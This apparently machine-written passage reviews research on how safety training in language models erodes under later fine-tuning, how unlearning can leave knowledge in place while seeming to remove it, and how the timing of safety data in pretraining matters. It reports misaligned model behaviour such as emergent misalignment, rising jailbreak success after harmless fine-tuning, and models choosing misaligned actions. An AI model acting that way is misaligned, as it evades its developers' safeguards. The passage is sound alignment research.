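The theory also pools all the data and ignores its order. On that view, 500 million tokens about well-behaved AI should have much less effect than 5.5 billion. In *Alignment Pretraining*, however, the smaller amount worked nearly as well when it came at the end. Ji and colleagues say the theory's main weakness is an assumption about how the data is distributed, and that cost prevented them from testing elasticity over a model's whole training.

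### A pull that works in both directions

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the same reversals without giving pretraining a special role. Let p be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. In the simplest version of their theory, each step of fine-tuning changes p in proportion to

p(1 − p) × [(1 − p)C₋ − pC₊ + F]

F is the push from the new training data. C₊ measures how narrow the model's choice of next word is when it is writing an aligned answer, and C₋ measures the same for a misaligned one. C is 1 if the model always picks the same word and 0.1 if it picks equally among ten words.

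Suppose C₊ and C₋ are both 0.5. When p is 0.9, the terms without F add up to −0.4, so the model tends to become less aligned. When p is 0.1, they add up to +0.4, and it tends to become more aligned. These terms push the model away from whatever it currently does most, and the effect is stronger when those answers are narrow. Safety training that teaches one stock refusal should therefore be easier to undo than training that teaches many different ones. Huang and colleagues saw changes consistent with this in controlled fine-tuning runs with more and less varied data. The derivation assumes that the way training on one example affects others stays fairly stable, which existing evidence supports only for limited amounts of fine-tuning.

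They also found that a model that had learned safe behaviour and then lost it in later fine-tuning relearned it faster than it had first learned it. The same pattern held for emergent misalignment and for positive or negative tone. Models presumably also relearn misbehaviour faster after later training has suppressed it. The robot policy whose drawer skill came back after 250 steps of fine-tuning is at least consistent with that.

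Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's alignment. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 harmless examples chosen from 15,000 in different ways. Before fine-tuning, attacks that asked for harmful content succeeded 2.1% of the time.

| Harmless examples used | Successful attacks | Difference from the pretrained model's outputs | Difference from the aligned model's outputs |
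|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Those with middling gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Training on the examples that required the biggest changes did the most damage and left the model's outputs closest to those of the pretrained model, as elasticity predicts. But many of these examples had very short answers, whereas the assistant had learned to write long ones. Training on them may have undone that style, and some of the safety training with it, without any pull toward pretrained behaviour that depends on the amount of pretraining data.

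Bach and colleagues also checked whether these examples pushed the weights back towards their pretrained values. In parts of the last layer, they did so slightly more than other examples, with effect sizes between 0.18 and 0.41 across two models, but in the middle layers they did not. The evidence clearly shows that suppressed behaviour can return after harmless training, but the volume of pretraining is still only one possible explanation.

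### Unlearning what pretraining taught

If going back is too expensive, the developer can try to unlearn the early material in the finished model. Earlier comparisons found that models give up fine-tuned knowledge more easily than pretrained knowledge, but how hard the pretrained kind looks depends on how one tests for it. Chew and colleagues tuned nine unlearning methods separately and used them to remove real people, landmarks and other concepts from models that take images and text. They then tested the models on examples they had not used for the unlearning. These are some of the scores on classification questions:

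| Model | Targeted concepts, shown in pictures | Targeted concepts, named in text | Other concepts, shown in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 74.9% | 79.9% | 72.3% |
| After Gradient-Difference | 4.3% | 0% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, original | 88.8% | 86.3% | 86.7% |
| After SCRUB | 3.1% | 41.2% | 84.1% |
| After RMU | 2.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

When tested with questions about pictures, SCRUB and RMU seem to remove pretrained knowledge with almost no harm to other knowledge. But the model could still answer many or most of the same questions in text. Gradient-Difference removed the knowledge from LLaVA for both picture and text questions, but it also lowered the score on other concepts by a third, although LLaVA got better at other types of question about those concepts. A developer who tests only with pictures or only with text could easily mistake a partial removal for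 a full one that does little harm.

The gap between pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge may also depend on the choice of examples. Kawakami and colleagues picked celebrities the model already had good knowledge of. These celebrities probably appeared often in its training data, and facts that appear often are harder to remove.

The best removal method may also depend on when the knowledge was acquired. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) compared ordinary unlearning with knowledge editing, which rewrites particular facts in the weights. Editing seemed to work better on pretrained knowledge, and ordinary unlearning on fine-tuned knowledge. Two of the five editing methods, WISE and AlphaEdit, did well throughout, while two others sometimes left the model unable to answer questions about what it should have retained. These results concern facts, and a tendency to deceive or seek power is not stored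 as a single fact that editing could rewrite.

### Adding safety data instead

Developers can also try to prevent early misbehaviour by adding safety data to pretraining, and here too the timing matters. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 1.7 billion weights each on 600 billion tokens. All four received safe text. Three also received reworked harmful web text, starting at the beginning of training, after 20% of it or after 60%. The reworked text might, for example, explain why the original was dangerous or present it as a request that an assistant refuses.

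When the base models generated text in the ordinary way, the one that had seen only safe text was the least safe. The models that started receiving the reworked text after 20% or 60% of training were the safest. All the models were then fine-tuned on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety. After this fine-tuning, the model that had started at 20% was the safest.

Starting at the beginning of training was best when the model generated text differently, with a search procedure. In some versions, the team had marked harmful passages with a special tag. The search kept several drafts and dropped those in which the tag was most likely to come next. This method depends on the model recognising harmful text, and the model did so better the earlier it had begun to see the tags.

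An earlier start also meant more safety data in total, so the experiment doesn't isolate timing. But safety did not rise steadily with the amount of data, which suggests that timing also had some effect. Sam and colleagues suspect that a model integrates safety lessons more deeply once it has learned the basics of language. The results are evidence against the rule that the earliest lessons last longest. They also suggest that removing everything a model learned about harm in pretraining could leave it less safe, because it would no longer recognise what to avoid.

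Tice and colleagues report the most practical result for a model that has already finished pretraining. They trained a finished base model on one billion more tokens, half of them from documents about well-behaved AI, before the usual post-training. The resulting model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on such documents throughout pretraining. Its average score on seven ability tests was 47%, compared with 45% for that model and 49% for the ordinary one. A developer using this method would have to repeat post-training but not pretraining. They would need to know what kind of misbehaviour to write documents about, but not when the model had learned it.
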